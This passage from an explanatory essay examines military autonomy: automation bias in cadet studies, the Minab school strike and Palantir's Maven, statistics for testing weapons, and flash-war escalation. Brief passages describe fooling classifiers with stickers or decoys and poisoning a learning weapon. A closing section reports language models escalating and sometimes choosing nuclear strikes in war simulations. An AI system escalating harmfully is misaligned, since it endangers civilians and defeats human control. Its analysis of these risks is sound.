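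People with a little knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, overconfidence among people with a little knowledge, and better judgement among those with more.

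But the percentages measure how often people switched answers, including when they switched to the correct one. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The experiment shows that knowledge of AI affects how much people rely on it, but doesn't by itself show how often they rely on it wrongly.

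Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were no older than 25. When the AI's advice was wrong and participants could see enough of the aircraft to know it, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8 per cent of cases and the civilians in about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The uncertainty ranges, 4 to 12 per cent and 15 to 21 per cent, don't overlap, so the difference is probably real.

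The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. Each cadet had five of these easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, which should give about 524 rounds with AI advice. The study counts 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. Cadets who kept their answer in those rounds were not rejecting the advice.

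Even the 8 per cent may not carry over to a war. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a supervisor often sees the machine's conclusion first. The AI's advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A sergeant whose drones have been right 200 times in a row is likely to check the next alarm less carefully than a cadet whose adviser was wrong a minute ago. The cadets were also students taking a survey of about 12 minutes for a little course credit, while a supervisor in a war may be tired and believe a missile is coming.

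### The school in Minab

The strike on the Iranian school in Minab shows that people can fail to catch an error even when they have much longer than a minute. People chose and approved that target. The software they used, Palantir's Maven Smart System, is a decision-support system, and it didn't decide to launch the missiles or launch them.

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the strike. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It reports that two missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. UN and Iranian officials had counted at least 168 deaths.

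The military's main intelligence database still listed the school as part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. But commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. Bloomberg reported that an analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

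Two accounts of the satellite images conflict, but according to both, the information behind the target was badly out of date. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2017 and 2018, which do show it.

Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data to help staff view and coordinate operations. Staff entered the Minab site, still wrongly classified, along with other possible targets, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. The officials said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir said it was not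 responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

People supplied the false classification of a school as a base, and nothing in these accounts establishes that an algorithm made that mistake. Other staff seem to have assumed that the software would catch the error. This is a form of automation bias, because they treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was correct.

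The supervisors were also short of time and of colleagues whose job was to look for civilians. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense Secretary Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. If a civilian-harm review took an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take ten people two and a half 40-hour weeks, and one person 25 weeks. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because the military chose not to involve them. Such reviews weren't mandatory, and officials didn't know whether one would have exposed the error.

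American targets normally pass through several stages of review, yet nobody stopped this one. Reviewers who all depend on the same record provide little more protection than one reviewer does. If five people working from separate sources each had an even chance of spotting an error, all five would miss it only once in 32 times, but if they all relied on the same wrong database entry, they could miss it every time.

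UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon has not published the report of its inquiry, and in October 2026 officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until the report is published, the account of what staff expected from Maven depends on anonymous sources who were close to the inquiry.

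Supporters of military AI could draw the opposite lesson from Minab, since people were in the loop throughout and the children were still killed. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some. A program that compared the database with recent satellite images might well have detected the football pitch. But it would help only if it had information that the reviewers lacked, and staff who knew about the new checks might rely on the software even more.

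### Better training and better screens

The cadets' results offer some hope that supervisors can learn to resist automation bias. West Point teaches its students about AI and its limits, and they were warier of it than the civilians were. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. The cadets also gave more weight to well-tested advisers, as a supervisor should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

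Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and the civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. The content of the training also matters. The Patriot crew were fully trained, and had learned to trust the system as part of that training.

Designers can also change what the supervisor sees. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the most effective designs make people examine a machine's output critically and verify it independently. It also suggests that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The sergeant's screen could show the picture but hide the score until she had given her own answer. It could also show nearby friendly units, so that she saw the engineers' position next to the launcher. The Defense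 Science Board wanted new displays and software for Patriot, along with new training.

These changes seem worthwhile, but they take time. If they lengthen each check from 40 to 50 seconds, the sergeant with ten drones can check only 72 alarms an hour, and 48 go unchecked. To check them all, the army would need a second sergeant, and each would spend 50 minutes of every hour checking. Autonomy was supposed to let a few people operate many drones, but careful supervision requires more people and so removes some of that benefit.

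### When the radio link fails

Training and screen design don't help if the supervisor and the weapon can't communicate. The drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contacting an operator, and jamming can cut off a munition that has one. Without contact, a supervisor can't stop a wrong attack, even if the army's policy says a human is "on the loop."

Sending data more slowly can make some radio links harder to jam, but it delays pictures much more than orders to stop. A small thermal picture might be 20 kilobytes, or 160,000 bits. At 2,400 bits a second, it would take 67 seconds to arrive, more than five times as long as the munition's dive. A coded order to stop might be 100 bits long and arrive in about a twentieth of a second. The sergeant might therefore be unable to see what the munition is about to attack but still able to call it off.

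An order to stop the munition would be useful when headquarters learns from another source that the attack should not go ahead. If the engineers report that they have captured the launcher, or the governments sign a ceasefire, the sergeant can stop the munition without seeing a picture. She could not protect a family who had stopped their car beside the wood, because nobody would have told her they were there.

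If the army lets the munition keep flying without communications, instead of making it return or destroy itself, the person who decides to launch it is the last one who can prevent a wrong attack. That person has to rely on the preset options and on tests that other people carried out months earlier.

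## Can anyone show in advance that the weapon is safe enough?

Suppose the invented munition attacked the wrong object once in every 5,000 test engagements, and nearly all the errors involved one model of grain trailer, which the classifier almost always mistakes for a launcher. Few of these trailers stood on the test ranges, but at harvest time the fields are full of them. A commander about to launch the munition over farmland in August may be reassured by the one-in-5,000 figure, which is accurate but almost useless for judging the risk of this flight.

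The commander has evidence of reliability but needs predictability. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as knowledge of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A system is predictable in a narrow sense if people know how it works, and in a broad sense if they know what will result from using it. An anti-personnel mine may never fail, and its users know that weight sets it off, but they don't know who will step on it or when.

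All autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because something in their surroundings triggers the attack. A weapon with a learned classifier is often unpredictable in the narrow sense too, because engineers can't trace how the classifier reaches a result the way they can with a hand-written rule.

Wood and Rebera distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could follow each step but there are far too many steps to follow them all. It is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it even with unlimited time. This can happen if the system rewrote its own program during a mission and nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running. Wood and Rebera think virtually all systems trained on large data sets are opaque in both ways.

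Testers can't try every possible picture. Even a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with 256 levels of heat allows about 10⁶¹⁶ different pictures. Most are meaningless noise, but nobody can list the ones that a battlefield will produce. The ICRC points out that testers can't even know what percentage of a system's possible outputs they have covered.

Supporters can reply that people rely on many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because patients who took it got better. That is a good reply, but it makes the case for an opaque weapon depend almost entirely on its trials.

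### What 3,000 clean trials prove

A trial is one complete engagement in which a harmless munition finds an object, decides to attack and dives, while observers on the ground record what the object was. If the true rate of wrongful attacks is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of one in 1,000, that chance falls to 5 per cent after 2,995 trials. An army that has run about 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000.

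If one wrongful attack occurs, the army needs about 4,700 trials to make the same claim. It then has to find the *n* at which the chance of seeing either none or one falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

Smaller tests support much weaker claims, again with 95 per cent confidence:

| Trials without a wrongful attack | Rate that the army can claim to be below |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
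| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A weapon that strikes the wrong object one time in eight could still pass twenty demonstrations without an error. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 trials without an error.

The test can also fail weapons that are better than the standard requires. A munition that errs once in 3,000 engagements has a third of the permitted error rate, but only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would have to err no more than about once in 28,000 engagements. Manufacturers will therefore ask to fix the fault and start again. If the army allows three attempts and the fixes achieve nothing, the chance that a weapon that errs once in 1,000 engagements will pass rises from 5 to 14 per cent.

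At twenty flights a day, 3,000 trials take 150 days. A large programme could afford that, though a small drone company might not. But the flights count as 3,000 independent trials only if they differ enough from one another, and a test range has a limited number of vehicles. Suppose the testers own 30 and fly against each of them 100 times. The number of independent trials to which this is equivalent is roughly

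*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *m* is the number of flights per vehicle and *r* measures how alike the results for one vehicle are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *r* is only 0.1, the 3,000 flights are equivalent to about 275 trials. The testers could then claim a rate below 1.1 per cent, eleven times the rate they set out to prove.

### Why the trials have to resemble the war

A weapon with a low overall rate can also do badly in particular settings. If an army divides 3,000 clean trials equally among ten settings, such as farmland, forest and town, it has 300 in each, which is enough to claim a rate below 1 per cent in any one of them. The commander in August needs the farmland result, preferably from harvest time. Because of distribution shift, even 3,000 clean trials on a desert range would be weak evidence about his flight.

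Better test sites can't fully solve the problem of an enemy who adapts. The calculation assumes that each kind of situation will occur about as often in the war as it did in the tests, but the enemy chooses many of those situations. Suppose some arrangement of warm panels makes the classifier score a garden shed at 0.95. Such a shed would probably never appear in random trials, but an enemy who discovered the arrangement could put one in every village, and the munition would attack nearly all of them. If he captured a munition, he could test thousands of arrangements on it, since a frozen classifier gives the same picture the same score each time.

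The ICRC cites research in which a few small stickers made the kind of image recognition used in self-driving cars mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. It says users should assume that in a war the enemy is constantly trying such tricks. An army should have a team of its own play the enemy. If ten people fail to fool the munition in a month, that is useful evidence, but nobody can convert it into an error rate, because the next ten may be cleverer.

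Simulation can add an enormous number of trials, but its results can't show that it is accurate. If 200 of a million simulated attacks are wrongful, the simulated rate is one in 5,000. Showing with real flights alone that the true rate is no higher would take about 15,000 trials with no wrongful attack, and the developers hoped to avoid that expense by using simulation.

Simulation is more useful for finding situations to test in real trials. Suppose it shows errors when a grain trailer stands against trees, a scene that occurs in one engagement in 100. The testers build the scene and fly against 300 variations of it without an error, so they can claim an error rate below 1 per cent in that scene. The scene then accounts for fewer than one wrongful attack in 10,000 engagements. Random trials would have taken 30,000 flights to support the same claim.

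This saving depends on knowing how common the scene is and on having missed no other bad ones. According to the ICRC, an accurate simulation requires knowing all critical scenarios and how to re-create them faithfully. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, has urged the Pentagon to make more use of digital twins (virtual copies of a particular system) in weapons testing generally. CNAS (2025) cautions that technical scores for a system or one of its parts may not correlate directly with how the system performs in operations.

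Some accidents happen without any part failing. On a cold, windy day, twenty munitions might run low on battery at the same time and fly to their preset self-destruction site, where refugees have been camping since the morning. The battery sensors, the navigation and the rule that sent them there would all have worked as the engineers intended.

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that what happens in one part directly affects another. It cites Chernobyl, the two lost space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, all of which had careful designers. Inevitable accidents can still be rare, as they are with modern airliners. But airlines achieved that record over decades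 of flights, with investigators who could examine the wreckage and no enemy trying to cause crashes.

### Safer than a soldier?

One in 1,000 is an arbitrary standard. Supporters often propose another, based on Arkin's claim that a machine need only behave better than soldiers. Meeting that standard can require far less testing. If soldiers attack the wrong target 2 per cent of the time, 149 trials without an error are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the machine does better. If soldiers are wrong 20 per cent of the time, 14 are enough.

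Human error is common. Friendly fire caused about a quarter of American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a car around Kabul for about eight hours before a strike on it killed ten civilians, seven of them children. But neither fact gives a rate of wrongful attacks. Friendly fire's share was high partly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were a large share of the system's engagements but a small share of friendly sorties. They are also a poor measure of how often people err without software, because the crews were relying on it.

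Estimates of civilian harm vary even more. In a 2017 investigation for *The New York Times Magazine*, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian, a rate 31 times higher than the coalition acknowledged. A machine that killed civilians in 2 per cent of its strikes would do so a tenth as often as people by the reporters' count, but about three times as often by the coalition's. Not every strike that kills a civilian is wrongful, since humanitarian law permits some incidental deaths.

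A fair comparison would give people and machines the same kinds of target in the same places and count errors by the same rules. It would also include the times each held fire, because a soldier who correctly spares a farmer leaves no damage to count. The people should have the best equipment the army could otherwise give them, which makes a pilot with terminal guidance a more relevant comparison for the munition than a frightened soldier with a rifle.

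The figures for Maven and human analysts come closer to such a comparison, and the people did better, but the figures are at least two years old and measure identification rather than attacks. An army could run a better test by showing pilots and software the same 3,000 recorded scenes, giving them the same few seconds to decide, and checking their answers against what was really there. The pilots would lack the radio reports and other background they would have in a real operation, so the test would probably understate their ability.

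Even a fair comparison of error rates would leave out the number of strikes. If people carry out 1,000 strikes with a 2 per cent error rate, they make 20 wrongful attacks. If machines lower the rate to 0.5 per cent and the army carries out 10,000 strikes, they make 50. Because the machines' error rate is a quarter as high, civilians would be worse off once the army launched more than 4,000 strikes. Cheap munitions that need no pilots make such an increase quite likely.

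Supporters can answer that the larger campaign also makes 9,950 correct strikes instead of 980. The army would make one wrongful attack for every 199 correct ones, compared with one for every 49 before. That is a gain if the additional 9,000 strikes replace shelling or shorten the war, but not if the army starts attacking targets it previously considered not worth a pilot's time. A test can only limit the rate of wrongful attacks, so someone has to limit the number of attacks separately.

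The standard also depends on who chooses it. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues treat predictability as a spectrum and propose weighing it together with the likelihood and severity of harm, so a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable if it could do almost no damage. They also mention a British safety principle under which operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, it wouldn't be enough for the munition to be safer than a soldier if a cheap second sensor would make it safer still.

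They want many parties to set the thresholds together, but acknowledge that it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community when the risk crosses borders. The army gains most from a permissive standard, while people living in the area the weapon searches bear much of the risk and are unlikely to take part in the discussion.

### Updates and weapons that keep learning

Suppose the munition passes its 3,000 trials in June. In July the enemy starts covering its launchers with hay, so the developers retrain the classifier on pictures from the front. The June trials tested the old version, which the army no longer uses, and another full set would last until December. Wood and Rebera note that developers who retrain a system every few weeks or months may replace a version before anyone has finished reviewing it.

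The army can test an update without starting from scratch. Testers can run the old and new versions on 100,000 recorded pictures that neither saw in training, then examine only the pictures on which the two versions would act differently. If there are 400 of these and the new version is right about nearly all of them, that is decent evidence that the update has done no harm in familiar conditions. It is weaker evidence about hay, which testers would need new flights to check.

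A weapon that learns during use would keep changing, and no one would have a chance to run even this comparison. The ICRC observes that most civilian developers stop training a system before they release it, because combining training and use leads to more errors. It mentions a chatbot, released by Microsoft in 2016, that kept learning from conversations and soon expressed extremist views. An enemy could similarly exploit a learning weapon by showing it decoys until it learned to ignore real launchers.

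A learning weapon also needs feedback on whether its decisions were correct. An attack destroys the munition, and the others in its group have data showing only that it dived at something. If they record each attacked object as a confirmed launcher, one mistake can cause more. A grain trailer that scored 0.91 becomes an example of a launcher, so the next trailer might score 0.94 and the one after that 0.96. A person could correct the record, but only after visiting the site or studying good pictures of it.

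Hua (2020), by contrast, argues in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that requiring human approval before every attack might lead to more civilian deaths, because learning weapons could process far more information than a commander and adapt to uncertain surroundings. Hua endorses a standard proposed by the lawyer Alan Schuller, under which a weapon needs no further human control during the mission if it is reasonably predictable that it will comply with humanitarian law. Hua adds that armies should program such weapons to make compliance as likely as possible, for instance by minimising civilian harm.

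This standard is sensible for a weapon whose behaviour somebody can predict, but it is hard to meet with a weapon that will have changed since its tests. Programming the weapon to minimise civilian harm would help only if it could detect that harm, and the munition that dived at the trailer never detected that it had hit a trailer.

If the model is frozen, an enemy who changes camouflage faster than the army can retest will keep finding ways to evade it. But a frozen classifier that wasn't trained on images of hay will mostly err by missing launchers, whereas an untested change to the target profile can cause weapons to attack trailers. For choosing targets, it is therefore safer to freeze the classifier in flight, collect pictures, and retrain and retest on the ground. An army could still let a munition learn to correct for a crosswind. It could also let the munition raise its own threshold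 for identifying a target in unfamiliar conditions, provided the munition could never lower that threshold. The wording that states negotiated in the CCW restricts important changes to a weapon's mission parameters, but seems to allow learning to correct for a crosswind.

### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the article doesn't require it to publish the result. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its approval process under Directive 3000.09 includes a legal review.

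In reviewing the invented munition, the army's lawyers would ask whether a treaty bans it and whether its warhead causes needless suffering, and the answers would be the same as for an ordinary missile. They would then have to decide whether the army can direct it at a specific military objective, which for a learned classifier depends on test results. With 300 clean trials over farmland and none over towns, they might approve it for farmland, subject to limits on area and time, and refuse it for towns. The approval should also name the classifier version and the pass mark, because changing either could invalidate the evidence.

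A weapon that learned in the field would have no fixed version to test. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* argues that such a weapon almost certainly can't undergo the testing that the law requires. On this view, using a weapon that could alter its own programming would breach both Article 36 and the prohibition on weapons that an army can't direct or whose effects it can't limit.

The argument is convincing for a weapon that rewrites its own target profile over farmland, because a state that approves a weapon without being able to tell how it will behave has hardly determined anything. But the argument does not hold for all weapons that learn in the field. A reviewer could assess a munition that adjusts only its steering, or one confined to an empty stretch of sea where even its worst mistake would hit nobody.

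### American testing in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which testers find out whether a weapon works under realistic conditions. In 2025 the department added two guidebooks on developmental testing, which engineers do while they are still building a system. The department's office for developmental testing acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI systems and that the methods and tools are still emerging.

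The Pentagon office that oversees operational testing has lost many of its staff. The armed services have their own test teams, but this office sets policy and independently assesses major weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work there. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the cuts were expected to save more than $300 million a year.

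The office had 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, according to totals from the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the starting figure as 126, and it isn't clear why the two differ. By January 2026 the office had lost about half of its civilian posts if it started with 89, or nearly two-thirds if it started with 126.

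The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, partly for ordinary reasons such as finished tests and cancelled programmes. Even so, staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. The reorganisation also abolished the unit that handled emerging technologies, though it created others for cyber and space. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast route to the field that skips some of the usual steps, Military Times reported. Staff worried that the services could use that route to avoid realistic testing.

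These figures cover all kinds of weapons, and the auditors identified a risk without confirming that any faulty system had reached troops. Hegseth has defended the general approach, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point, because soldiers can die while a useful weapon is still being tested. But with an autonomous weapon, some of the added risk falls on civilians near its targets, who don't benefit when troops get it sooner.

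The division that promotes the responsible use of AI across the Pentagon is also short of people. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). According to *GAO* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April, and a council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The department agreed to address the staffing problem, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

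Outsiders can also see fewer test results. On 30 July 2026 the test office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website. The Pentagon said it did so because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish these reports online.

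The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for a weapon with a learned classifier, since an enemy could use a list of the disguises that fooled it. But the department could withhold that list and still publish how many trials it ran, in what kinds of terrain, and how many of the attacks were wrongful.

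## Can fast machine decisions start or widen a fight?

A trial flight tests one munition at a time, but in a war an army may have hundreds in the air, all running the same software, and the enemy may have hundreds of its own. An incident could then turn into a battle because many copies of a weapon make the same mistake at once, or because the two sides' weapons react to each other before anyone can intervene.

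### One flaw in 500 weapons

When weapons share a flaw, wrongful attacks happen together, though their average number stays the same. Suppose 500 munitions are used in one night, each with a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful attack, so that on average five go wrong. If their faults are independent, the chance of 20 or more wrongful attacks is less than one in a million. If they all share one flaw, and the condition that triggers it has a 1 per cent chance of arising that night, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 500 go wrong.

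A government can apologise for five scattered mistaken strikes, which the other side may see as accidents. But five hundred in one night look like an offensive, and the country they hit may retaliate before it hears any explanation.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) gives a real example of a shared flaw. Eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

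An army could buy five different classifiers and put each in 100 munitions. If their flaws were unrelated, the chance of all 500 munitions failing together would fall to one in ten billion, but the chance of at least one group of 100 failing would rise from 1 to 4.9 per cent. Classifiers trained on the same pictures tend to share weaknesses, so the chance of all 500 failing together would fall by less than this.

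Scharre thinks people are safer in this respect, because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. People do share errors when they have similar training, as the Patriot crews did, or rely on the same database, as the reviewers of the Minab target did. But 500 pilots would probably hear about the first few wrong strikes in time for some to hold fire.

### Scharre's argument about damage

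Scharre, then at CNAS, is concerned about how much damage a failing autonomous weapon can do before a person stops it. He has this concern even though he assumes that the weapon works lawfully under most conditions and accepts that it may fail less often than one under human control. The damage depends on the weapon's warhead, number of shots, speed and range, and on how soon someone can intervene. An army then has to add up the damage across every weapon of that type in operation.

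He compares four weapons that hunt radars, all with the same faulty seeker:

- The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew already know or suspect is there. If it hits the wrong one, they can stop firing HARMs.
- The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours, so it has more chances to find a wrong target, but it can attack only once.
- A reusable drone that asks permission for each shot might send one missile astray before its controller notices.
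- The same drone without that requirement could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

Reusable drones create another danger in a crisis. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because nobody can recover it. But an army can send a reusable drone on patrol before any fighting has started. If the drone is allowed to attack on its own, it could fire the first shot of a war. This could happen even if it correctly identified an enemy radar, because its government might not have wanted to attack at that time.

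Scharre also relies on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which concerns the same complex, tightly coupled systems that UNIDIR worried about. Perrow's main example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. A pressure-release valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

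The operators had the authority and the controls to act, but they didn't understand what was happening. Two opposing armies would have a harder time, because each would also need to understand the other's secret software.

Perrow's theory gives no failure rate, so a commander can't use it to judge whether to expect a failure within ten years or a thousand. Scharre's argument is more useful as another reason to set limits on time and on the number of attacks, and to require a person's approval before the next attack.

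### When two sides' machines react to each other

Suppose two rival navies send armed drone boats into a disputed strait. The first navy's boats point a targeting radar at any vessel that comes within two kilometres. The second navy's boats jam any targeting radar that locks on to them. The first navy's boats treat jamming at close range as the start of an attack, and fire. Each rule is defensible by itself, but together they could take two boats from passing each other to shooting in ten seconds, and neither navy could have predicted this from its own rules alone.

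Whether a fight grows depends on how much force each side uses in reply, not on how fast it replies. If each side answers with 20 per cent more force than it has just received, ten replies multiply the force by about six (1.2¹⁰). If each answers with 10 per cent less, ten replies reduce it to about a third. Faster replies leave people less time to change these rules. Over ten replies, governments have ten days to talk if there is one reply a day, but only five minutes if there is one every 30 seconds.

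CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a fear of such "flash wars". The name recalls the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs briefly sent American share prices into a steep fall. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in a joint report that September:

1. At 2.32 pm, on an already nervous day, an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set it to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
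2. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and then resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster.
3. Other buyers withdrew. Between 2.41 and shortly after 2.45, the price of the contracts fell by more than 5 per cent, and the fall spread to individual shares.
4. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.
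5. For some minutes a few shares still traded at absurd prices, from one cent to $100,000. Most were back to normal by three o'clock, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

As with the drone boats, the programs could do this without malfunctioning. People still dispute how much blame the big seller deserves, and prosecutors later charged a British trader whose fake orders, they said, had contributed.

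War differs from trading in several ways, most of which make it more dangerous. The trading pause worked because the programs all traded through an exchange that could stop them at once, whereas no shared authority can stop opposing armed forces. Existing traffic rules don't suit uncrewed vessels either. The naval analyst Tom Shugart told Breaking Defense that some agreements require precautions that these vessels can't take, such as posting lookouts, while others cover only ships and aircraft with crews. CNAS (2024) proposed that the United States and China agree on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems. These could help each navy predict what the other's boats will do, but they wouldn't give anyone the power to stop both sides' boats. Deaths also can't be reversed the way trades can be cancelled, and no navy profits from joining a fight the way an investor profits from buying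 cheap shares.

Trading programs act within thousandths of a second, but weapons have to travel, and attack drones take minutes or hours to arrive. Jamming, cyberattacks and missile defence can approach the speed of a market, but an invasion can't. A flash war is therefore most plausible as a sudden local clash, after which governments would still have to decide whether to keep fighting.

### RAND's war game

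RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game on this problem for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance China, the dominant power in East Asia. All four countries had autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and used those settings to signal resolve.

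The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, recounts the moves in the wargame. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI adviser, with little effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched. Next, an AI directed China to blockade a single Japanese port with one destroyer. The American side couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed.

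China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that Japan and the United States had sent to hunt its submarines. The two countries responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew with casualties. China declared victory and the game ended, though the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

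Yuna Huh Wong, the study's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other and no one would care. But the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". She concluded that the machines had escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage.

RAND lists the speed of autonomous systems as a cause of the inadvertent escalation. But misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much in the moves it recounts. The AI's odd blockade confused the other side, China may have seen uncrewed targets as low risk, and Japan and the United States chose to sink the submarine. This was also a single game, and other players might have stopped after the failed blockade.

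RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, which mostly described Japan and the United States. It judged escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the field, which better described China. But the safer arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting while China decided when to escalate.

### Language models with a menu of actions

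More recent games replace the human players with language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and have them choose from a fixed list of actions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack.

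Researchers ran each simulation ten times, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). All five models escalated at first, the simulated countries tended to start arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions remained more common than escalatory ones. The models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

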